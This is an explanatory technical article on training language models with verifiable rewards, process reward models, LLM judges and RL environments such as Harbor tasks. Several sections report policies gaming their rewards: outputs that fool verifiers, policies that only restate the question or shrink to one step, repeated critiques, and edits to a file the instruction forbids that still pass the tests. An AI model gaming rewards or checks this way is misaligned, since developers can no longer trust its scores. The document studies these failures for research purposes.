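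For coding tasks, the verifier runs the policy's code on a set of tests, because many different programs can solve the same task and a comparison with one reference solution would not work. For instructions such as a required format, Lambert and colleagues wrote a separate checking function for each type of constraint. Their training set had about 15,000 prompts with such constraints and 15,000 maths problems.

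### Eight attempts at one problem

A reward of 1 doesn't show how much the policy should change, since a pass on an easy problem is what the model would have produced anyway. Learning algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. Tülu 3's developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets the expected reward from a value model, a second network that is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves the memory and computing that this network needs. It uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem instead:

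Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing attempt has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
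|---|---|---|
| 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none failed |

The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the other six. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the update penalizes a correct line in a failed solution as much as it penalizes the mistake.

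If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, set the result to zero because the problem is too easy or too hard for the current policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a version with a small constant added to the denominator, which also makes the result zero. The KL penalty still applies, but the reward contributes nothing to the update.

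This takes a lot of compute on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, about 92 percent of groups of eight will contain no passing attempt. With groups of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is about 53 percent. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per prompt than other algorithms, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing attempts at the same prompt.

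The group-relative advantage works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* first used it with a trained reward model, and Tülu 3 combined a verifier with PPO.

### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed rule needs no training data, takes up no memory on the processors that run the policy, and does not have to be retrained when the policy changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek adds that it is harder to exploit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the fullest case for them.

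DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags, separate from the answer. In maths, the policy had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. In programming, a compiler ran the code on test cases. Neither reward favoured any particular way of solving a problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

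DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because its researchers had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. The first reason is plausible given the scale of the training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, more than five million in all, so even a rare kind of error in a reward model would probably have come up and earned R1-Zero a reward.

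The published evidence for this is indirect. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek did use a learned reward for helpfulness on general prompts. In one run, this reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contest problems. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This is good evidence that a policy can exploit a learned reward, but it doesn't compare a neural scorer with a rule on the same maths problems.

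In a closer comparison on GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues found that using the verifier's result alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it, which seemed to introduce noise. They still used a reward model for the value model that PPO needs, which worked best when it started as a copy of a general reward model.

Their gains from RLVR were modest. The final 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 percent on GSM8K. When the team weakened the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from its starting point, average scores usually fell. Even a rule that is hard to exploit can therefore lead to overoptimisation, because it measures only a small part of what the developers want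 from the model.

Higher benchmark scores are also weak evidence that a reward was accurate. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, cites a finding that random and incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

### What an answer check takes for granted

The reference answer has to be right for the verifier to reward correct attempts. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors, but each of these can harm training with GRPO. If seven of eight attempts are correct and the eighth makes the same mistake as the reference, the mistaken attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38.

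In programming, tests replace the reference answer, and someone has to write them. When DeepSeek prepared R1's first training examples, it collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. It had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. It then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests and kept the tests that caught known faulty submissions, so a new kind of error could still pass them all.

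The program also has to extract the answer correctly. If a solution to the cookie problem ends with "each person eats 6 of the 96 cookies", a program that takes the last number extracts 96 and returns 0. Lambert and colleagues found that models often didn't follow the format requested for MATH. Looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised the same model's score by as much as 10 points. They used the same flexible method to compute rewards. A stricter method would have rewarded the policy partly for learning the format.

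The last assumption is that the developer wants only a right final answer. Some solutions reach one by flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021, and others by luck. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. A policy that guesses at random among four options will pass two times in eight on average. When two of eight pass, each lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a real solution would.

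DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is difficult to determine. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which neither of its two rewards discouraged. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

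### How the meaning of "verifier" changed

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* uses "verifier" for a network trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. To train it, Cobbe and colleagues had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each one by whether its final answer was right. Many people would now call this verifier an outcome reward model (ORM), a learned model that scores whether a finished answer is right.

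The researchers used these scores to select answers, not as a reward for training. The language model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the program returned the one that the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Performance improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then began to fall. The researchers attribute the fall to solutions that fool the verifier.

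In that work, the comparison with a reference answer only supplied labels for the network. *DeepSeekMath* carried the arrangement over to reinforcement learning. A rule checked answers, and a reward model trained on the results scored the policy's attempts. RLVR removes the network and uses the rule's result directly as the reward. Cobbe and colleagues could not have done this for new problems, which have no reference answer, but developers have one for every training problem. The word "verifier" then came to mean the rule. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, uses a "rule-based verifier" to evaluate each attempt.

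DeepSeek instead used "reward model" more broadly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists both a "rule-based" and a "model-based" reward model, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits its reliable rewards to a "rule-based reward model" while rejecting neural ones for reasoning. Lambert and colleagues would say that the same procedure replaces the reward model. They differ from DeepSeek on whether a reward model has to be learned, not on how the training works.

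"Verifier" is also still used in its older sense, for a learned model. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), subtitled *Reward Modeling as Next-Token Prediction*, the verifiers are language models. A reader can't tell from "verifier" alone whether a fixed program or a learned model produced the score. "Programmatic verifier" is clearer for the program, and "LLM judge" for a language model that scores attempts.

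### Judges that compare answers with a reference

Developers use LLM judges because many correct answers are hard for a program to recognise. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3 percent of the maths problems in their collection of exam questions had a single-number answer, which a rule could check. The figure was 45.4 percent for questions from many subjects. The reference answers to their high school maths problems averaged 54 words, compared with one word in GSM8K.

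Their judge receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. In a second version, the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to "correct", so an uncertain judgment gives a reward between 0 and 1. They first used a judge with 72 billion parameters, then trained one with 7 billion to reproduce its judgments. They call the judge both a verifier and a reward model. They still classify the method as RLVR because every question has a reference answer.

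A fixed program was not always a good alternative. In one set of runs on school maths, the model had 43.4 percent accuracy before training. Rewarding it for including the reference answer's exact text raised accuracy to 57.2 percent, but rewarding it for the share of words in common with the reference lowered accuracy to 41.7 percent.

Su and colleagues also used the 72-billion-parameter judge to measure these accuracies. Its judgments closely matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the two models could make the same mistakes, so agreement with human graders would be stronger evidence.

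### Rubrics as rewards

For many questions, no single reference answer covers everything that makes a response good. Medical advice may need to mention a warning sign, recommend a test and avoid a dangerous drug. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which a language model wrote with a reference answer to hand. An LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

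r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common error 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important criterion and one error to avoid. A response that misses only the important criterion earns 2.9/3.6, or about 0.81.

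Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case with one criterion and a program to check it. But their best results came from a version without the formula, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one score from 1 to 10. On 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, a policy trained this way scored 35.9 percent. Training with a judge that had only a reference answer gave 31.7 percent, and with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 23.9 percent. When the model that wrote the rubrics had no reference answers, the score was 32.0 percent. Much of the benefit therefore depended on having good reference answers.

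The same language model judged answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly. But the rubric-trained policies also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where results depend much less on how a judge scores answers.

Rubrics can also be useful when the answer is known. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

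### A learned verifier for proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked on proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. They trained a language model to list a proof's faults and score it without a reference solution. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scores 0. They call this model a verifier and use it "as the reward model" for a second model that writes proofs.

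Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|,

provided that it used the required format. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the faults. The team therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. By the meta-verifier's own measure, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

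The proof-writing model has to produce a proof and an assessment of it. If it follows the format, its reward is

0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of its self-assessment.

The second part depends on how close the model's score for its own proof is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it lists are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and gives it full marks earns 0. If it scores the same proof 0 and describes the faults accurately, it earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The best way to earn a high reward is therefore to find and fix faults before submitting the proof.

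As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The team had the verifier analyze each new proof many times and used meta-verification to confirm any faults it reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human labeling entirely in the last two training rounds. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

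This verifier is more like a preference reward model than the program that checks Beth's cookies, because it learned from human judgments and the model it trains may learn to exploit its mistakes. But the mathematicians judged whether each proof was correct, while a preference reward model learns which of two answers people preferred. In the final test, mathematicians graded the proofs, not the verifier. Using a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

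## Process reward models as rewards, value estimates or step checkers

DeepSeek's proof verifier gives one score to a whole proof. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so a mistake in the last line need not count against earlier lines. Writers disagree about what a step's score means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines it as the probability that the step is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the correctness definition but notes in a footnote that other authors' PRMs behave like value functions. Some researchers instead score a step by how much it changes the probability of success.

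### What each model learns from

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whole solutions labeled by whether their final answers are correct, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did. If the ORM gives a solution probability r of being correct, the loss is −log r when the label is 1 and −log(1 − r) when it is 0. A PRM usually applies the same loss to every step, so the developer needs a label for each one.

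Like a process reward model (PRM), a value function can score an unfinished solution. Its score is the expected future reward from that point under a particular policy. PPO uses this estimate only as a baseline to compare the reward against, while a PRM's score can be the reward itself.

| | Training data | Output | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Whole solutions with a right or wrong label | Probability that the finished answer is right | Choosing among solutions; a reward at the end |
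| PRM | Solutions with a label for each step | A score for each step | Choosing among solutions; guiding a search; a reward after each step |
| Value function | A policy's rollouts and their rewards | Expected future reward from this point | Computing advantages; guiding a search |

### Whether the step is correct

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for single steps in solutions to MATH problems. The labelers rated each step good, neutral or bad. The researchers scored a whole solution by taking the product or the minimum of the PRM's step scores. With step labels, their model solved 78 percent of a representative subset of MATH, significantly more than with labels for final answers only.

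A correctness label is meant to describe the step itself, regardless of what comes afterwards, but it still depends on the earlier steps. If one line adds two numbers wrongly and the next correctly doubles the result, labelers could reasonably disagree about whether the second line is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* therefore uses only the position of the first error as its label.

### How often a solution succeeds from here

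Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that only a trained mathematician can follow. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with sampling. They cut a solution off after each step, had a language model write eight continuations from there, and compared the final answers with the reference answer. A step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained their PRM on hard labels for the steps of about 440,000 solutions.

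To test the PRM, they had a 70-billion-parameter language model write 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM scored each solution by its worst step, and they kept the highest-scoring one. This gave 44.5 percent accuracy, compared with 40.4 percent for an ORM and 39.4 percent for a majority vote. The PRM also worked as a reward. PPO with a reward after every step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, while PPO with an ORM's reward at the end of each solution raised it to 31.3 percent.

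Wang and colleagues checked their labels by hand on 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86 percent accurate. More continuations made the labels less accurate, probably because a wrong step then had more chances to be followed by a right answer.

### Scores for a failed solution

Suppose a language model solves a problem in five of eight attempts. It then writes a four-step solution that ends in a wrong answer, and the developer samples eight continuations after each step.

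| | Success rate | Hard label | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5/8 | | |
| Step 1 | 6/8 | 1 | +1/8 |
| Step 2 | 5/8 | 1 | −1/8 |
| Step 3 | 1/8 | 1 | −4/8 |
| Step 4 | 0/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Sum over the steps | 1.5 | 3 | −5/8 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* scores a whole solution by adding up the success rates, with an optional discount. Without the discount, this failed solution earns 1.5, while a correct one-step solution would earn only 1. Longer solutions also earn more, since every step with any chance of success adds to the total.

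When the developer adds up the changes instead, the intermediate success rates cancel, leaving the final rate minus the starting rate of 5/8. A solution therefore gets 0 − 5/8 = −5/8 if its final answer is wrong and 1 − 5/8 = +3/8 if it is right, regardless of its length.

Now suppose the model begins by restating the question. The restatement is correct but useless, so the chance of success stays at 5/8. A PRM that checks correctness would score it close to the maximum, unless its training labels treated irrelevant steps as worse than useful ones. A PRM that estimates success would give it 5/8, and one that measures change would give it 0. If the developer uses the sum of the success estimates as the reward, five restatements earn more than three points.

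The success rates don't show where the mistake is. Step 3 may contain an error that one continuation recovered from, or it may be a correct step towards a difficult calculation that the model usually gets wrong. Telling which requires reading the step. Small changes may also be noise. With eight continuations at each point, the standard error of the change at step 2 is about 0.23, nearly twice the change itself.

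### How much the step changed the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change in the probability of success, because a success rate mixes the quality of the step with the quality of everything before it. This matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps only the most promising ones. In one of their examples, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 because it started from a strong position. The search discards a weaker position, even though a step from there raised the chance by 0.20.

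The change is an advantage in the sense used in reinforcement learning. If a developer measures it with the policy in training, it adds nothing, because the learning algorithm already computes that policy's advantages from the outcome. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the change with a different policy, which they call the prover. They train a network, a process advantage verifier (PAV), to predict it. The credit for a step is

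Q(step) + α × A(step),

where Q is the current policy's chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight. Each step gets its own A, not the sum of all later changes. A useful first step can therefore gain credit even when the solution fails.

The choice of prover makes a large difference. One option is a policy that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Applied to the failed solution above, the formula gives these changes:

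| Prover | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| Best of 4 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Best of 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

The solution is the same in every row, but most of the blame moves from step 3 to step 4 as the prover gets stronger. A success rate, or a change in it, therefore depends on both the step and the model that continues from it. Using it to judge the step assumes that this model's chance of success is the right standard. If the prover can succeed from almost any point in a solution, most steps make no difference to its success rate. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success rates as the reward, instead of the changes in those rates, the resulting policies only rephrased the question.

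Setlur and colleagues tested PAVs on MATH using Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A best-of-4 prover worked best for search. Beam search with PAVs was more than 8 percent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, PAVs raised accuracy by more than 7 percent over an ORM's reward and needed about a sixth as much training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2 percent.

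### Predicting success and finding errors

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether a model trained on success rates can also find mistakes. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on labels from three sources: people, an LLM judge and sampled continuations. In one test, ProcessBench, the model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. A high F1 score requires doing well on solutions both with and without errors. In the other test, the PRM chose the best of eight solutions, and only the chosen solution's final answer was graded.

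| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The differences in the last column are small, and majority vote scored 66.2 percent, higher than all three PRMs. The gap on ProcessBench is much larger, and the PRM trained on human labels scored highest there with less than a third of the data.

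Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that continuations measure future success, which a value function should predict, while a PRM should judge the current step. Their policy often reached right answers through wrong steps, and a PRM that gives such solutions low scores can lose accuracy when only the final answer counts. This may also help explain why Wang and colleagues found that they could choose solutions to MATH problems better with their automatic labels than with PRM800K. They themselves attributed the result to their larger dataset and to PRM800K's use of solutions from GPT-4, whose output differed from that of the models they tested.

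Some PRMs are poor at finding wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, the task that best distinguishes a PRM from an answer check. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* located the error 13.9 percent of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on human labels located it 38.2 percent of the time. Another of their 7-billion-parameter PRMs reached 53.9 percent. They trained it only on solutions where an LLM judge and the sampled continuations gave the same location for the error. In an earlier trial, this filter removed about 60 percent of the data.

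How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them or taking the lowest is reasonable. But if the scores are success rates of continuations from each step, a correct solution with rates of 4/8, 6/8 and 8/8 has a product of only 0.375. For PRMs trained on continuations, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better, since it already takes the whole solution into account. Using only the last score makes the PRM work much like an ORM.

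### The case for scoring steps

Good step scores make it possible to penalize only the part of a failed attempt that went wrong, which GRPO cannot do with only a final reward. They also let the policy learn from problems it never solves. The benefit should be greatest for long solutions, where a final reward is least informative about any one step.

Step scores can also penalize a right answer with bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that when only the final answer mattered, outcome feedback was enough and needed fewer labels. Reducing reasoning errors, which matters in uses such as education, required process feedback or an approximation of it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that models guess answers and then check them because a correct guess earns the same final-answer reward as a correct derivation. The paper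 presents this as a conjecture and does not test it in a training experiment.

### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three objections. The first is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Setlur and colleagues start a new step at each new line, and Zhang and colleagues at each blank line, but a policy can change its layout during training. The second is that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and human labeling does not scale. The third is a stronger version of the paper's general objection to neural reward models, that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

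DeepSeek says that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and can help guide a search. It found their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation, but published no figures for these attempts. It cautions that its failure does not show that the approach cannot work. Setlur and colleagues found evidence that it can, though on much smaller models.

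The best evidence about exploitation comes from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it as the reward for models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately. In one training example, the first three steps set out an approach and the next six carried it out with mistakes. The PRM correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores, but the update made the opening steps more probable and the wrong steps less probable, so the policy learned to write only the opening.

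Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, which researchers already used to rank solutions. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. With this change, training with the PRM matched training on verifiable rewards in 30 percent as many steps. Their best model also used verifiable rewards for a tenth of the data and averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

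These results count against the strongest reading of "inevitably", because much of the damage came from the way the scores were added up. But taking the minimum did not remove every loophole. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies reduce their solutions to a single step, or to none. Training with verifiable rewards could also collapse within five updates when the verifier marked long, repetitive solutions correct.

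*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure with written critiques. The model's process reward depended on how closely its critiques matched human critiques. Late in a long training run, the model learned to repeat the same critique many times, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repetition.

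### Scoring an agent's actions

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications in mathematics, code, robotics and agents. It is unclear how much the leading labs use PRMs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says OpenAI is believed to have used them for its o1 reasoning model, but this is an inference from the company's published research, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o1.

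The correctness definition is harder to apply to agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome. For example, opening a settings menu may be a necessary step or a detour, depending on what the agent does next. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes AgentPRM, which scores each step by its promise and progress. AgentPRM therefore resembles a value function and a PAV more than a step checker. Web-Shepherd, another PRM for agents, learns from annotated sessions on websites.

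Developers also have to decide how much of a session counts as one step. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which covers agents that analyze data, a step consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting output. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate software through a graphical interface, distinguishes methods that judge each action within a fixed window of context from methods that reward milestones. Its own method scores single actions and groups of actions, then revises the group scores based on the whole session. This method does not assume that a step can be judged alone, but it has to wait until the session is over.

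Some recent PRMs score steps against explicit standards. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a medical agent with a rubric for each kind of step, such as searching for evidence or giving an answer, and compares steps taken in similar situations. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores both the logic of a step and how well the documents the model retrieved support it. For mathematical proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

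A general-purpose model can score steps without being trained for the task. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted as a judge, scored 87.9, while Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM scored 78.3. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* uses a general-purpose model with no task-specific training to judge an agent's steps and adds the result to the advantage.

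*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned PRM with a program that checks each step against a declared specification. It describes PRMs as learned verifiers that bring back the opacity and the risk of gaming that RLVR had removed, and it calls its method reward verification rather than reward modeling. DeepSeek uses "reward model" more broadly, so this program would count as a process reward model in DeepSeek's terms.

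## RL environments as packages of tasks, tools and graders

Training an agent to operate a website or repair a program requires software for it to act on and thousands of tasks that a program or a judge can score. Since 2025, people in the AI industry have used "RL environment" for a package of such software and tasks. In an interview study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain define the environment as the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with whatever determines their effects, such as a file system or a simulated application. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. Companies often build and sell environments and tasks together, so in practice the term covers both.

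### One coding task in the Harbor format

Harbor is an open framework for running such tasks. Its developers also made Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, stored together in a directory. Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* gives a small example in which the model must compile a Go program.

| File or folder | Contents in the Go task |
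|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The prompt: compile the source code in `/app/src`, put a working program at `/app/bin/main`, and do not modify any Go files |
| `task.toml` | Settings: a 15-minute limit, one processor and 4 GB of memory |
| `environment/` | The source file `main.go` and a Dockerfile, the recipe for building the container |
| `tests/test.sh` | A script that checks the result and writes the reward |
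| `solution/solve.sh` | A reference solution, which should pass every test |

The container is an isolated system with its own files and programs. A developer can start many identical copies of it, so every attempt begins from the same state. The reference solution is optional, but public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench require one so that the author can check the tests, since a failure by `solve.sh` means something in the task is broken.

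Some optional settings also make cheating harder. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the task's author can cut off internet access, and can run the model's commands and the test script under different user accounts.

### From reset to reward

Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how TRL, the company's training library, uses these files. One rollout of the Go task would go as follows:

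1. The training program calls `reset` with the task's directory. Harbor starts the container and returns the instruction, which becomes the model's prompt.
2. The model calls a tool. The simplest setup has only one, which runs a shell command, and the model might use it to list the files in `/app/src`.
3. The container runs the command, and TRL adds the output to the text that the model reads. The model might then try `go build -o /app/bin/main /app/src/main.go`, get an error message, and correct the command.
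4. The rollout ends when the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit, which is 25 rounds of calls in Hugging Face's example.
5. Harbor copies the `tests` folder into the container and runs `test.sh`, which writes 1 or 0 to a file named `reward.txt`.
6. TRL reads the number. With eight rollouts of the same task, GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the model.

In classical RL terms, the container supplies the transitions, the test script is the reward function, and the task's files set the starting state. The test script is separate and runs once, whereas every call to `step` in Gym returns a reward.

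Harbor adds the tests at step 5 because a model that found them in the container earlier could write something that passes them without following the instruction. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists building the tests into the container as a common error under the older format. Even hidden tests check only what their author thought of. If `test.sh` just runs the finished program, a model that edits `main.go` when the instruction forbids it still earns a reward of 1. To catch the edit, the author would have to add a test that compares the file with the original.

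In Harbor, "environment" means only the container, which is one part of a task. In *The Environment Model*, by Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing and software for training models, an environment is a Python module that holds a dataset of prompts, a harness and a set of scoring functions, so one environment contains many tasks. Developers also disagree about whether the harness belongs in the package. These differing definitions make counts of environments hard to compare. The title of Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* advertises more than 365,000 environments, but the figure is the number of tasks, which come from 23 collections.

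### A cloned application with hundreds of tasks

A code repository takes little work to set up, so a coding environment usually holds a single task. A copy of a website or a spreadsheet program takes much more work, but Barber and Denain report that one copy can support hundreds of tasks. In their example of an Airbnb clone, the model receives a structured description of the page and has to click and type to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The grader checks the final answer. In an Excel clone, the model makes a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. For the next task, the developer can keep the spreadsheet program and change only the data, prompt and grader.

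*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes software from the company HUD that turns an existing application into an environment. The model calls `click(x,y)` or `type(text)`, and a server translates the call into an action in the application and returns the result. Developers can also combine applications in one environment. For example, if they combine a chat program, a browser and a code editor, the model can receive a message asking for a change when it is halfway through a programming task.

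Many office tasks change records instead of producing an answer, so the grader has to inspect the application's data. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives the example of a simulated customer who wants to return a purchase. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the order, follows a written returns policy and issues a refund. The grader checks that the shop's database ends in the correct state, what the agent told the customer, and whether the agent followed the policy.

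### One package for training, testing and examples

Terminal-Bench began as a benchmark. According to Harbor, its developers were surprised when people also used it for reinforcement learning and to generate examples for supervised training. All three uses need a task, somewhere to attempt it and a score. To benchmark a model, a developer averages the scores and leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the scores to update the model. For supervised training, the developer keeps the successful rollouts and trains a model to imitate them.

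Prime Intellect says that "RL environments and agent evals are the same abstraction". Its *Own Your Intelligence* gives the example of using a single command to start a training run on AutomationBench, a benchmark of 600 tasks from the software company Zapier. The same files can also be used in different programs. Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, for instance, documents how to run Harbor tasks in Inspect, a separate framework for evaluating models.

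Environments are used mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for this use outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Supervised training is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build, because it needs only one good rollout per task, whereas GRPO needs several with different scores. A founder said that labs behind the leaders are more interested in supervised training, since large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Sellers don't always know which use a customer has in mind. Kourabi and Patel report that labs also save the logs of old runs and reuse them in mid-training, a stage between general training on text and the final training for particular skills.

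Using one package for both training and evaluation has two practical limits. First, a model trained on a benchmark's tasks may score well on them without having become better at others, so the developer has to hold some tasks back. This takes some care. Prime Intellect's 23 collections, for example, include the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, behind the same interface as the rest. Second, a benchmark can run a finished product such as Claude Code inside the container, but TRL cannot train on such a run because it needs the tokens that the model under training produced at each turn, along with their probabilities.

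### Epoch AI's interviews

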